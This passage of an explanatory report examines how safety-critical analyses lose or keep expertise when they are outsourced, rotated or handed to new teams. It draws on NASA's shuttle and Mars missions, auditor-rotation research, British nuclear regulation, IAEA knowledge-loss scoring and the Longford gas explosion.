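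Contractors can also gain experience from many clients. Serious accidents are rare at any one plant, so an analyst who has studied forty ammonia tanks will probably have seen more strange failures than someone who has looked after one for twenty years. Third-party evaluators who test several companies' AI models may have a similar advantage. The advantage should be greatest when clients have similar equipment, but the finding that surgeons gained little from operations at other hospitals is a reason not to expect too much. Experience with other clients could hardly have helped with the Nimrod, because only the RAF flew it.

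A third argument is that contractors can outlast their clients' reorganisations. The MOD restructured repeatedly between 1998 and 2006, and a stable supplier may then retain more knowledge of a system than the customer does. Margarita Howard, chief executive of the defence and aerospace contractor HX5, makes this case in The Ritz Herald's *Margarita Howard on What NASA's Insourcing Leaves Behind*. She concedes that an engineer's own expertise leaves with the engineer, but maintains that a well-run firm keeps knowledge of the programme, including its costs, people and pitfalls, through the records it makes during the work.

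Howard has a commercial interest in this view, and most of what she describes is explicit knowledge. According to the article, American contractors generally have to keep certain contract records for three years after final payment. Aircraft and nuclear plants last for decades, so a customer that wants the records for longer should ask for them in the contract.

The case for contractors is therefore strongest when the work needs rare specialists and the contract keeps them on the job, lets them talk to operators, and pays as much for reporting an unresolved hazard as for closing it. Even then, the customer needs a few people who have done similar analyses themselves. Few firms could have matched BAE's experience, but nobody at the MOD read its reports closely enough to see what was missing.

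### NASA's attempt to take work back

NASA is now trying to reverse this process. In 2025 nearly 4,000 of its civil servants, about 20%, left under the government's offers of paid leave and early retirement. *Isaacman's "NASA Force" Envisions Term-Limited Industry Positions in NASA* (2026) adds that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, laid off another 550.

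Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, announced in February 2026 that the agency had lost or outsourced many of its core engineering skills. Contractors made up 75% of its workforce, according to SAN's *Why NASA wants to own its brilliance once again*. The departure of civil servants in 2025 explains only a small part of that share, which would have been about 71% beforehand if the number of contractors had stayed constant.

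In a directive to staff, published in *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies* (2026), Isaacman wrote that dependence on outside firms had eroded NASA's own abilities and deprived it of "critical institutional knowledge". He said it had also added more than a billion dollars a year in overhead, although managers had expected outsourcing to make the workforce more flexible. He called for a strong core of civil servants, with contractors for less central work and busy periods.

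One way to build that core is to hire the contractors' staff. The Ritz Herald reports that contractors who staffed mission control at the Johnson Space Center in Houston have already become civil servants, and that engineering jobs are next. SatNews' *NASA Converts Test Expert Ray Williams to Civil Servant* (2026) describes an individual example from July. This is probably the least harmful kind of reassignment, because the analyst changes employers but can keep doing the same analysis, often with the same colleagues. It also gives NASA people who can judge contractors' work because they used to do it.

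The other main recruitment plan, NASA Force, which will bring in industry specialists for about two years, looks less suited to rebuilding judgement. These specialists may have skills that NASA lacks and could teach the permanent staff a lot. But the nuclear weapons designers thought that even a newcomer with the right background needed five years to become useful. If spacecraft analysis is at all similar, many of these recruits will leave before they know NASA's systems well. Isaacman wants astronauts back on the Moon in 2028, which may explain the preference for people who can start quickly.

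NASA told SAN that its budget allowed for the new staff, but it had not decided how many to hire. Estella Hernández Gillette, who heads an association of former Johnson Space Center staff, said she had seen such swings before in more than 60 years of involvement with the agency. If she is right, the engineers NASA is hiring now could leave under a later administrator.

NASA has continued to reorganise. In May 2026 it merged several headquarters departments and announced that it would invite bids to run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory when the current contract expires (*NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, 2026). Isaacman said the aim was not to cut jobs. But in September employees told Eisner that abrupt relocations over the previous several months had left them without equipment and colleagues they needed to build spacecraft (*NASA rushed engineers out of their labs*, 2026).

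## When does a new team do better than the old one?

The engineers at Huntington Beach knew Crater better than anybody, yet according to Boeing they too would have cleared *Columbia*'s leading edge, because they shared the belief that foam could not break it. Long experience can make some mistakes more likely. People who learned a job from one another may share a false belief that none of them has had a reason to test. They may see a warning sign so often without an accident that they stop treating it as a warning. And if they approved the system last year, reporting a problem now may mean admitting that they missed it then.

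Losing the old team could make an analysis safer against some errors. A new team has no past approvals to defend, and it may ask why people do something a certain way because it doesn't know. Fogbank's second team came to understand an impurity that the first had relied on without realising it.

### *Challenger* and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA and the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had known for years that the joint was not behaving as designed. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the problem kept recurring, but they neither tested the joint adequately nor fixed it, and they came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

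The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The original design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When some came back scorched, engineers investigated, found reasons to think that the seal would hold anyway, and classed the damage as acceptable. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. They compared the next case of damage with what they had already accepted, not with the original design, so the amount of damage they would accept gradually grew. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed the rules, did not think they were gambling with lives, and made decisions that each looked reasonable at the time.

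Someone who read the whole file from the beginning might have noticed how far the limit had moved. This was harder for the old team because it had made each of the decisions itself. Several experienced Thiokol engineers did argue against launching in the cold the night before the accident, but they were arguing against a long series of their own company's approvals. The commission that investigated the accident found that NASA had expected Thiokol to prove that a launch was unsafe. *Columbia*'s debris team later faced a similar demand to show a "mandatory" need for photographs.

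The Board found "unfortunate similarities" between the two accidents, though it said it would be wrong to claim that NASA had managed the shuttle the same way both times. After *Challenger*, NASA moved control of the programme to its headquarters, appointed new directors at three centres and set up a new safety office. But by the eve of *Columbia*'s last flight, according to the Board, NASA again showed too little concern about unexpected behaviour, its safety staff were again silent, and schedule pressure had returned. The Board concluded that an organisation's culture can survive reorganisations and the departure of key people.

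Changing the staff may not reduce complacency, because newcomers learn what is normal from the people around them, and they may learn it before they know enough to object. The Houston team was new to Crater, but it had the same employer and customer as the old team, and it worked among managers who had already signalled that the foam was not a safety issue. NASA seems to have ended up with a team that was inexperienced but still not independent.

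### Do new auditors make more mistakes?

The best measurements of this trade-off come from financial auditing. Each year, an outside audit firm checks a company's accounts for serious errors or fraud and signs an opinion that investors rely on. The job passes to new people when the company changes audit firms or when the firm appoints a new lead partner. If somebody later finds a serious error, the company has to correct its published accounts, so researchers have a record of some of the mistakes auditors missed.

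Early studies mostly found that new auditors did worse than established ones. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, matched clients of the six largest audit firms by industry and size, and used two indirect measures of the quality of the clients' accounts. Quality was lower when the auditor had been in place for two or three years than for four to eight, and they found no decline at nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004), as cited in *Audit Firm Size and Tenure* (Suryani, Winarningsih and colleagues, 2023), found that fraud was more common in an auditor's first three years and found no evidence linking it to long tenure.

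Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, used a more direct measure, a large firm's reviews of its own audits. The data covered 265 audits in the United States, according to *Research Insights*, a series from the International Federation of Accountants. First-year audits received lower ratings, and quality improved soon afterwards. For private companies, quality fell again once the firm had audited the same company for a very long time, whereas for companies registered with the US securities regulator, that was when a high-quality audit was most likely.

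Companies with bad accounts are more likely to fall out with their auditors and replace them. The new auditor is then in place when the problems come to light, without having caused them. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, found that relationships that would turn out to be long already differed from short ones at the start. When they followed the same company and auditor over time, they found no evidence that audit quality changed. This considerably weakens the case against new auditors, as well as any case against long-serving ones that rests on comparing short relationships with long ones.

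Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, asked instead how long an error lasts once it is in the accounts. They studied 3,465 misstatements from 2000 to 2013 and counted how many consecutive annual reports each one affected. They measured the auditor's tenure only up to the start of the error, so the error's length could not affect the measure. After adjusting for differences between companies, they found that, compared with errors under auditors with four to ten years' tenure, errors lasted about 9% less time under auditors with three years or less and about 6% longer under those with eleven years or more.

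Singer and Zhang's other test is closer to a reassignment. In 2002 the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, and all its clients had to find a new auditor. They identified 87 former Andersen clients whose accounts already contained an error, and compared them with 868 similar companies whose errors had begun at the same time but that had kept their auditors. The error affected an average of 2.98 annual reports at the former Andersen clients and 3.43 at the others. Some clients followed their old Andersen team to its new firm, and the benefit was smaller among companies that had probably done so. This suggests that the benefit came from new people rather than from the change of firm.

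The new auditors also had an unusual reason to be suspicious, since Andersen had collapsed in a scandal. Singer and Zhang found no significant difference in the effect among clients of the offices involved in the worst cases, but auditors may have distrusted all of Andersen's work. The study covers only errors that somebody eventually found.

### How can both kinds of failure be real?

Johnson and colleagues measured the quality of the accounts, while Singer and Zhang measured how long an error lasted. An auditor who is new to a business may let more errors into the accounts and still be quicker to notice one that has become part of the routine.

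The causes also develop at different speeds. Auditors know least about a client at the start, and one respondent to a Dutch survey thought it took three years to understand a client properly. Complacency and friendship with the client's managers take time to develop. The total risk can therefore be high in the first year, fall, and rise again much later, as it did for the private companies in Bell, Causholli and Knechel's study. But the timing is uncertain, because Singer and Zhang found that errors lasted longer with each extra year of tenure only during the first ten years. The auditor's growing knowledge could also partly offset growing complacency, which might be why Zhou and colleagues saw no change.

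The period just after a handover is probably more dangerous in safety analysis than in auditing. Auditors follow common standards, so a competent newcomer already knows most of the method, but an analyst who takes over a damage model has to learn the quirks of one model and one vehicle. The danger late in a long tenure may also be greater, because an analyst can go a whole career without an accident that shows a familiar assumption was wrong.

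### What happened when Europe forced companies to change auditors?

European Union rules that took effect in 2016 generally require listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years and their lead partner after seven. Countries may allow a longer period if the company puts the work out to tender, or up to 24 years if it appoints a second firm to share the audit.

New audit firms look at different things from their predecessors. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, compared the lists of most significant issues that auditors must publish, using 6,103 annual audits from 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. When neither the firm nor the partner changed, about 19% of the issues were new each year. A new firm raised that share by about 18 percentage points, and a new partner by only three. The lists show what the auditors concentrated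 on, but not whether those were the right issues.

The results for quality are less favourable. Italy has required companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation*, found that the quality of reported earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. Another Italian study, described by Zanella in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, found that audits were best in a firm's third and last three-year term, when the client could not reappoint it. By then the firm no longer had to please the client, but it also had six years' experience, so the result does not show which mattered more.

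Changing only the audit partner may work better than changing the whole firm. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, summarises research with Horton and Livne in which Italian audits appeared to improve with a new partner, with no further detectable gain from a new firm. They warn that the partner's effect might depend on the firm having to change as well. A later review, Cameran and Pettinicchio's *Auditor rotation* (2026), concludes that forcing companies to change audit firms has had limited or negative effects on quality, and that changing partners may be the better balance. A new partner can question old conclusions while keeping the staff who know the client. A safety organisation could similarly change the person who approves an analysis and keep most of the analysts.

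In the Netherlands, 74 of 114 listed companies changed audit firms between 2012 and 2016 because they expected a national rule that the government later dropped. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (de Jong, Hijink and in 't Veld, 2020) found that most of its indicators of audit quality had no statistical relationship with changing firms. In a survey of auditors, companies, regulators and users of accounts, 57% thought errors were more likely in the first year. Many auditors seem to have taken this risk seriously, since in at least 17 first-year audits the new firm listed its own takeover of the work among the most significant issues. Teams taking over safety work could easily add a similar warning to their first reports.

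The Dutch study also found that audit fees at the largest companies fell by an average of 9.4% in the first year, apparently because audit firms were competing for prestigious clients. The new auditor therefore had less money for the work when it had the most to learn. An organisation that reassigns a safety analysis to save money risks putting its new team in the same position.

### A second team alongside the first

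The American nuclear weapons laboratories get a fresh opinion on a design without losing the people who know it. For the B61 bomb and the W76 warhead, Los Alamos designs the nuclear components, and Livermore independently reviews the designs and whether they can meet the military's requirements. Livermore has weapons designers of its own, so its reviewers can criticise the physics as well as the paperwork. They also have less reason than Los Alamos's own staff to defend that laboratory's earlier decisions.

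The refurbishment of the B61, which GAO examined in the same 2009 report as Fogbank, shows the uses and limits of such a review. In 2001 the laboratories and factories estimated they would need until September 2008 to finish the first refurbished bomb. NNSA, the agency in charge, set a date of June 2006, partly to keep the work from coinciding with work on the W76. To save time, it overlapped stages of development that normally follow one another. It also assumed computer modelling would get the design right and the physical tests would succeed, so it left no time for repeats.

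Some of the tests failed. Livermore's reviewers and the Air Force both recommended delaying production and testing more, but NNSA went ahead with full production to keep to its schedule. It did some further tests afterwards and agreed to others, which it planned to finish only after all the refurbished bombs had returned to the stockpile. GAO found that the bombs did not meet all the aims of the refurbishment, though it did not report that they were unsafe.

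The reviewers had done their job, but they could not make NNSA wait. They also lacked a well-informed ally at the Air Force, the customer. Air Force officials said the officer responsible for day-to-day oversight did not have the technical or managerial expertise for the role. The Air Force did not object to the missing tests until most of the testing was over.

A more basic mistake was in the requirements. NNSA found that a plastic part did not work under certain conditions, and the effort to develop a substitute failed after adding $11 million to the cost. Those conditions came from 1960s requirements that the military no longer used. It took until March 2006 to change the requirement, after which the original plastic was acceptable. Someone other than the design reviewer has to ask whether the requirements still make sense, because a reviewer whose task is to check a design against them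 has little reason to do so.

### Replace, rotate or add a second team?

Replacing the whole team makes most sense when its members have a stake in a conclusion that now looks doubtful, and when the replacements come from outside the group that shared that conclusion. The Andersen clients are the closest example. Replacement is much safer if a check, such as a test with a known answer, will expose the new team's mistakes early. Otherwise the organisation may replace familiar errors with ones that nobody recognises.

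Rotation is better suited to work that recurs often and that many people are qualified to do. The audit evidence favours changing the person in charge over changing the whole organisation, and it favours leaving people in place for several years. Under a one-year rotation, like the one on OpenAI's safety committee, every member would always be in their first year unless some were reappointed.

A second team is the best choice when a mistake could kill people and another group of experts exists. It costs more and occupies scarce specialists, but the organisation keeps the old team's knowledge and gets a second opinion. The reviewers need access to the raw data and the right to question the assumptions, and anyone who overrules them should have to explain why in writing. They also need a different background from the first team. If Huntington Beach had run Crater alongside Houston, it might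 well have caught the misreading of the tile result, but it probably would have missed the danger to the leading edge because both teams believed the same thing about it.

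## How can the risk of a reassignment be judged beforehand?

An organisation that plans to move or replace a team can try to estimate what it will lose, usually with a method that comes from engineering. Before anyone alters a pipe in a chemical plant, an engineer normally has to describe the change, assess what could go wrong and get approval, and somebody checks the result afterwards. Regulators of hazardous industries now want employers to treat organisational changes in much the same way.

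Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says employers usually take less care over reorganisations than over changes to the plant. In 1992 fires killed five people at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford while workers were cleaning a vessel that contained potentially unstable sludge. A recent reorganisation had left inexperienced team leaders to organise the job under an overworked manager.

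### HSE's three steps

HSE's 2003 information sheet *Organisational change and major accident hazards* cites the Castleford fires and divides managing a change into getting organised, assessing the risks, and carrying out and monitoring the change. Employers do not have to follow it, but following it is enough to meet their general legal duties.

HSE recommends getting organised by putting a senior, influential manager in charge of the safety side of the change, writing down the procedure, and keeping a register of who does what to control the major hazards. The people affected, including contractors, should take part early because they know how the work is really done. Outside experts should challenge the plan, since managers who are keen on a reorganisation, or under orders to save money, find it hard to be objective about it.

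The risk assessment has to cover both the new arrangement and the transition to it. HSE describes two ways to assess the new arrangement. One is mapping, in which the employer lists everyone affected, what each person does, how long it takes and what skill it needs, and then checks that, for each task, someone in the new organisation has the time and ability to do it. The list should include occasional duties, such as a role in an emergency. The other is to work through how the new organisation would handle each of a set of plausible crises.

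HSE warns that most sites depend on unrecorded knowledge, relationships and activities, and suggests bringing these out in discussion during the mapping. Discussion will probably recover only some of them, since surgeons describing an operation left out many of the steps even when an interviewer prompted them. A map of the shuttle's debris analysis would have included running the Crater model, but might have omitted the habit of asking a senior colleague whether the answer looked right.

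HSE advises employers to make the change in stages, provide experienced supervisors for people in new roles, and cut no staff until preparations are complete. It also recommends deciding in advance how competent the new people must be before they take over. Employers should start measuring early signs of trouble, such as overtime or a maintenance backlog, before the change so that they have a baseline for comparison.

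Because the effects can be slow to appear, HSE recommends reviewing the change again six months to a year later and being willing to reverse it if it has created a significant risk. Reversal is harder for an analysis than for most other work. If the employer has dismissed the original team by then, there may be nobody to take the work back.

### The stricter rules for nuclear sites

A company that runs a nuclear site in Britain needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR's *LC 36* sets out Licence Condition 36 for inspectors. The condition requires the company to keep enough money and people to operate safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that could affect safety. The company must classify such changes by their importance and justify them in writing. ONR can order the company to stop a change, but expects to do so rarely.

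The starting point is the nuclear baseline, a record of the posts and skills the company needs to stay in control of safety. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) says it should include everyone whose work could affect nuclear safety, however junior, and specifically mentions the people who write safety cases and those who review them independently. Besides naming someone for every post, the company has to show that each person can realistically do the work, identify where it is short of people or skills, and plan how to fill the gaps.

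The baseline should also show that the company remains an intelligent customer for any work it buys. Some contractors can fill this role if they work within the company much as employees do, but the baseline must show which posts they hold. Before outsourcing an analysis, the company should ask who will be left to judge it. Nobody at the Ministry of Defence adequately judged the analysis done for the Nimrod.

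How closely ONR examines a change depends on how much harm it could do if the company planned or carried it out badly. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives four illustrative categories:

| Category | Possible effect on safety standards | Examples | ONR's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction | Sale of the company; large-scale outsourcing of work that matters to nuclear safety | Must agree before the change goes ahead |
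| 2 | Significant reduction | Changes to a whole department; a large cut to a team with a safety role | Receives at least 20 working days' notice and may require its agreement |
| 3 | Minor reduction | A small cut to a team; transfer of responsibilities between departments | Can inspect the company's register and call in a change |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leaving when a project ends | As for category 3 |

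A company must not choose a lower category because it plans to take precautions. It also must not divide a large change into small ones that each look harmless, which ONR calls "salami slicing". It has to review the combined effect of its changes from time to time, which could reveal a gradual decline like the one at Dounreay.

Most of the examples describe how many people a change affects, which is a poor guide to how much tacit expertise it puts at risk. Moving two analysts to another department looks like category 3, even if they are the only people who know when a model stops being valid. ONR tells companies to assume that any post could matter to safety until they have shown otherwise, and lists the loss of key staff as a danger of relocating an office. But it does not normally require an assessment when one person replaces another in the same job. The company only has to ensure that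 the successor is suitably qualified and experienced, and a successor who meets that standard can still know much less than their predecessor about a particular analysis.

Other British industries have looser rules. *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) explains that offshore operators and large chemical sites must revise their safety documents after a significant reorganisation, but that no regulation specifically controls how they manage the reorganisation. Railways must use a common European method to assess the risk of any change they judge significant.

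Licence Condition 36 applies to licence holders, but regulators can lose expertise too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost staff in 2025 and 2026. Its reviewers check the safety analyses that reactor operators submit and sometimes run their own calculations, so it needs people who know where an operator's model is likely to be weak. To judge whether it still has them, the Commission would have to count the experienced reviewers who have left and those who remain for each kind of analysis, because the total number of departures does not show this. Losing reviewers could make the Commission slower to find an operator's mistake or more likely to miss one, but it would not make the operator's analysis wrong, and it is not evidence that any reactor has become unsafe.

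### Scoring the loss of knowledge

A map or a baseline can show that an organisation depends on certain people, but not which of them to worry about first. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017) gives a simple way to rank them. The method came from the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility where Boyles had worked for 26 years. *Risk management of knowledge loss in nuclear industry organisations*, by Boyles, Kirschnick and colleagues (2009), had described it earlier. Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, has a similar scheme in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

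Managers give each employee two scores from 1 to 5, one for how soon the person will leave and one for how hard their knowledge would be to replace:

| Score | Expected departure | Knowledge the position needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; three to five years to learn; nobody ready to take over |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical, but with some documents or some people at other sites who have it; two to four years to learn |
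| 3 | Fourth calendar year | Important, but documented or shared with colleagues on site; one to two years to learn |
| 2 | Fifth calendar year | Covered by up-to-date procedures; less than a year to learn |
| 1 | Sixth calendar year or later | Common; new recruits need little extra training |

They then multiply the two scores, and the total determines what they should do:

- 20 to 25: act immediately, with a dated plan to replace the person and retain their knowledge.
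- 16 to 19: plan how and when to replace the person, including time for a successor to work alongside them.
- 10 to 15: look ahead to how the organisation will cover the work, for example by recruiting and training.
- 1 to 9: recognise what the position does and decide whether it will need a replacement.

A hypothetical team of three runs a damage model. The senior analyst knows from long experience when to distrust the model, has not written any of this down, and intends to stay for at least six years. The data specialist chooses the inputs, has partly documented them, and will retire in the third year. The junior analyst runs the model from a written procedure and is leaving this year. The employer then decides to give the analysis to another office next year and move any remaining team members to other work.

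| Analyst | Knowledge score | Departure score before the decision | Total | Departure score after the decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analyst | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Data specialist | 4 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 20 |
| Junior analyst | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Before the decision, the person with the most valuable knowledge has the lowest total. Nobody who expects to stay until the fourth year can score more than 15, however hard they would be to replace. This scoring is reasonable for planning retirements, which are usually predictable, but much less suitable for a reorganisation, which can take someone off an analysis within weeks.

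The IAEA partly addresses this problem by counting a transfer as a departure and asking for a plan to retain the knowledge of anyone who scores 5 for knowledge, even if they don't intend to leave. But it also lets managers estimate the departure date from an employee's age and length of service, which don't show whether a director is about to move the department. An organisation that calculates the scores this way and ignores the separate rule for people who score 5 would leave the senior analyst in the lowest band until after the move, even if its personnel records were accurate.

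Scoring people one at a time can also understate the risk when they all move together. Suppose the senior analyst had taught the data specialist when to distrust the model. Each would then get a lower knowledge score because the other could take over, but neither would be there after the reassignment. For a team move, it would be safer to score each person as if the others had gone.

The IAEA also describes a matrix that lists the skills a unit needs, how many people have each one, and who is about to move. It recommends using the matrix together with the individual knowledge scores, though the matrix is probably more useful for a reassignment. Neither measures whether the receiving team will know whom to call or whether its warnings will be taken seriously. The scores are also subjective. Managers tend to rate their best performers as irreplaceable, so the IAEA wants them to review the scores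 as a group.

### What would an assessment have caught at Longford?

Esso's gas plant at Longford, about 200 kilometres east of Melbourne, supplied most of the city's natural gas. On 25 September 1998 the pumps that circulated warm oil through part of the plant stopped. A heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to about −48°C, which made its steel brittle. When workers let hot oil back in, the exchanger broke open. The rupture and the fire that followed killed two people and injured eight, and most customers had no gas for about two weeks.

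Until 1991, engineers worked at the plant every day. Their job included what Esso called surveillance, such as studying trends and looking for the causes of recurring problems. After the company moved them to Melbourne in 1992, they spent more of their time on projects, and the plant's operators and supervisors took over much of the surveillance. The operators concentrated on keeping production going and did little trend analysis. The Royal Commission that investigated the accident concluded that Esso's own rules had required a risk assessment of the move and that nobody had done one.

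Esso set up a data link so that the engineers could monitor the plant from Melbourne, and it kept a company aeroplane to make visits easier. A manager mapping tasks could therefore have written that the engineers would continue the surveillance remotely, without asking how they would get each piece of information they relied on. About 70% of the plant's data was on paper charts, which operators threw away after use, and no data link could replace casual conversations with the operators. A review a year later would probably have found that the engineers were doing less surveillance than planned.

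An assessment would have been less likely to identify the hazard that killed people. Someone would have had to choose the loss of warm oil as one of the crises to work through, and the operations manager said after the accident that he had had no idea it was dangerous. A 1994 risk assessment of the plant did not cover low temperatures.

Other people in the company knew about the danger. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) notes that Exxon, Esso's parent company, had already warned that extreme cold could make equipment brittle. Esso's risk engineers had studied hypothetical accidents at this plant, at least two of which involved steel that cold might have made brittle, but the operators took no part and never learned the results. If an assessment of the move had brought the engineers and operators together to discuss what might go wrong, somebody might have mentioned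 the danger of brittle steel.

A direct study of the plant would have been a more reliable safeguard. Esso had planned a HAZOP, a systematic search for hazards, for 1995 and kept budgeting for it, but never carried it out. The Commission thought it inconceivable that such a study would have missed the problem. An earlier version of the operating instructions had included a step that would have prevented the accident, but it did not explain why the step mattered, and someone removed the step when the company standardised its procedures.

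Conlin and O'Meara (2004), in *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements*, came close to testing the procedures by applying an HSE-commissioned method for assessing staffing levels to the evidence given to the Royal Commission. Longford failed all six of the basic principles for detecting and handling an emergency, and every aspect of management for which there was enough evidence to judge. For example, one control room operator had received 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

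These results suggest that an assessment in the 1990s could have found serious weaknesses, although most of them concerned the control room rather than the missing engineers. But Conlin and O'Meara already knew that the plant had exploded, and they acknowledge that their evidence came from an inquiry looking for faults. Conlin had also helped to develop the method. A fairer test would apply it to several plants, including some that had no accident, without telling the assessors which plants those were.

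It is also uncertain how much the engineers' move contributed to the accident. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins considers it crucial, according to Understanding Society. The Commission criticised the move but blamed the accident mainly on poor training and inadequate procedures. It said only that Esso's efforts to control costs "may have been a contributing factor", in a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999), which itself blames cost-cutting. The staff at the scene had more than 200 years' combined experience at Longford, yet none recognised the danger. A resident engineer might have, particularly after a similar drop in temperature four weeks earlier that nobody reported. But the engineers had been gone for six years, and the company could have trained its operators in that time.

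### Do such assessments prevent harm?

There is little direct evidence that these methods work. HSE bases its advice on its experience as a regulator. The IAEA reports that its scoring method has proved useful at several nuclear plants, but supports this mainly with case studies of how the plants use it, not with a comparison of their errors before and after they adopted it.

The evidence for stricter rules comes mostly from accidents. Tait and Whitehead, who work for an engineering consultancy, think other industries could learn from the British nuclear system, and describe several disasters that followed badly managed changes. One was at the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary, where 30 fuel assemblies overheated in a cleaning tank in 2003. The plant had contracted out the cleaning, and its reactor operations staff had not reviewed or approved the procedures. Such cases show how a reorganisation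 can cause harm, but not how often an assessment would have prevented it, because nobody has counted the badly assessed changes that caused no trouble or the well-assessed ones that did.

Even a correct assessment may do little to reduce the risk. NASA's shuttle programme correctly predicted in October 2002 that moving the debris analysis would increase the risk, but its transition plan ended too early and nobody fully carried it out. ONR tries to prevent this by having companies complete the necessary preparations before a change goes ahead, and by retaining the power to stop it. This seems more likely to work than an assessment that managers can ignore, though it depends on the regulator having enough experts of its own.

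Major accidents are too rare to show whether risk assessments help, but employers could check whether the assessments predict smaller problems. They could record the scores before each reassignment, then count the errors reviewers find in the analysis over the next year or two and the times the receiving team has to ask the old one for help. If high risk scores were not followed by more errors and more requests for help, the scoring would need to change.

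## How can an analysis be handed over, and how can the handover be tested?

A risk assessment can show which knowledge a reassignment could lose, but someone still has to pass that knowledge to the new team and check that the team has learned it. NASA did little of either for the navigation of Mars Climate Orbiter, an uncrewed spacecraft that it lost on 23 September 1999. The navigators had seen signs of trouble five months before the loss, which people remember for a mix-up between metric and English units.

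### Mars Climate Orbiter

Spinning flywheels kept the spacecraft steady. Sunlight pressing on its solar panel built up momentum in the wheels, and small thrusters fired from time to time to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and put it in a file for the navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

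The written specification for that file called for newton-seconds, but the software supplied pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' program underestimated every push by that factor. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the navigators had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. The spacecraft's actual altitude was later estimated at 57 kilometres, below the minimum of 80 it needed to survive.

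JPL had one navigation team for the development and testing of Mars Climate Orbiter and another for its flight, and no navigator moved from the first to the second. The flight navigators joined shortly before launch. They had attended neither of the main design reviews and had not helped test the ground software. They were also working on an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, and expected Climate Orbiter to be much like it. But Global Surveyor had symmetrical solar panels, while Climate Orbiter's single panel made it lopsided, so its thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel the effect, but dropped the plan without telling the navigators.

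Formatting errors made the thruster file unusable for the first four months. Within a week of starting to use it, in April 1999, the navigators could see that something was wrong with the figures. They could not easily measure the error because most of the thrust was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and radio tracking could not detect it directly. The spacecraft also calculated the effect of each firing in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. They pursued the discrepancies by email instead of filing a formal anomaly report. Four days after the spacecraft was lost, they consulted its engineers about the problem, and the unit error was discovered two days later.

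NASA (2000), the board's second report, attributes the wrong unit in the software largely to an inexperienced development team without enough experienced people to guide it. The handover did not cause that error. The program had also accepted deep cuts in money and staff, and a single navigator and a team leader handled Climate Orbiter while their project flew three missions at once. The development navigators might have missed the error too, since nobody appears to have tested the software from end to end. But they would probably have known about the lopsided panel and the spacecraft's own data. Much of what the flight navigators lacked was relational knowledge, in Collins's sense, which a few long conversations could have supplied.

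### From written records to a transfer of authority

The originating team should begin by recording the validated range of its models and the reasons for its past judgements, while everyone is still there to check the record. NASA has had a formal standard for this since 2008. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues explain in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that the agency wrote the standard in response to the *Columbia* accident, after a review found that no federal agency had one.

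The current version, NASA (2024), applies to models that support critical decisions. It requires a record of the validated range, the units of every quantity, the known defects, and each assumption with its reasons and consequences. Anyone who uses a model outside its validated range must attach a warning to the result, stating the limit, how far they exceeded it, and how this could affect the result. Under that rule, Crater's prediction for *Columbia* would have needed a warning that included the factor of 640.

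The standard has much less detail on how analysts decided earlier cases. A team could add a short log of what the model predicted each time, what the analysts concluded, why, and what would have changed their minds. Cognitive task analysis can help fill gaps in these records. Only the written part of a handover can reach people the organisation has not yet hired. But written records only help if somebody follows them, and Climate Orbiter's programmers did not follow a specification that named the correct unit.

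The next step is an overlap period, which the originating team leads at first. During this period, the new team picks up habits that neither team would think to mention, such as the patience that the Glasgow physicists learned from watching Chekhov. Planning the overlap by number of analyses would be better than planning it in weeks, as managers usually do. A team that does one major analysis every four months will complete only one or two in a six-month overlap, and these may be easy. The originating team can make up for this by reworking its hardest old cases aloud.

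Drug companies face a similar problem when they move production because of a relocation or merger. The World Health Organization's guidelines on technology transfer (WHO, 2011) called for a documented plan and trained, knowledgeable staff for such moves. WHO (2022) updated these guidelines.

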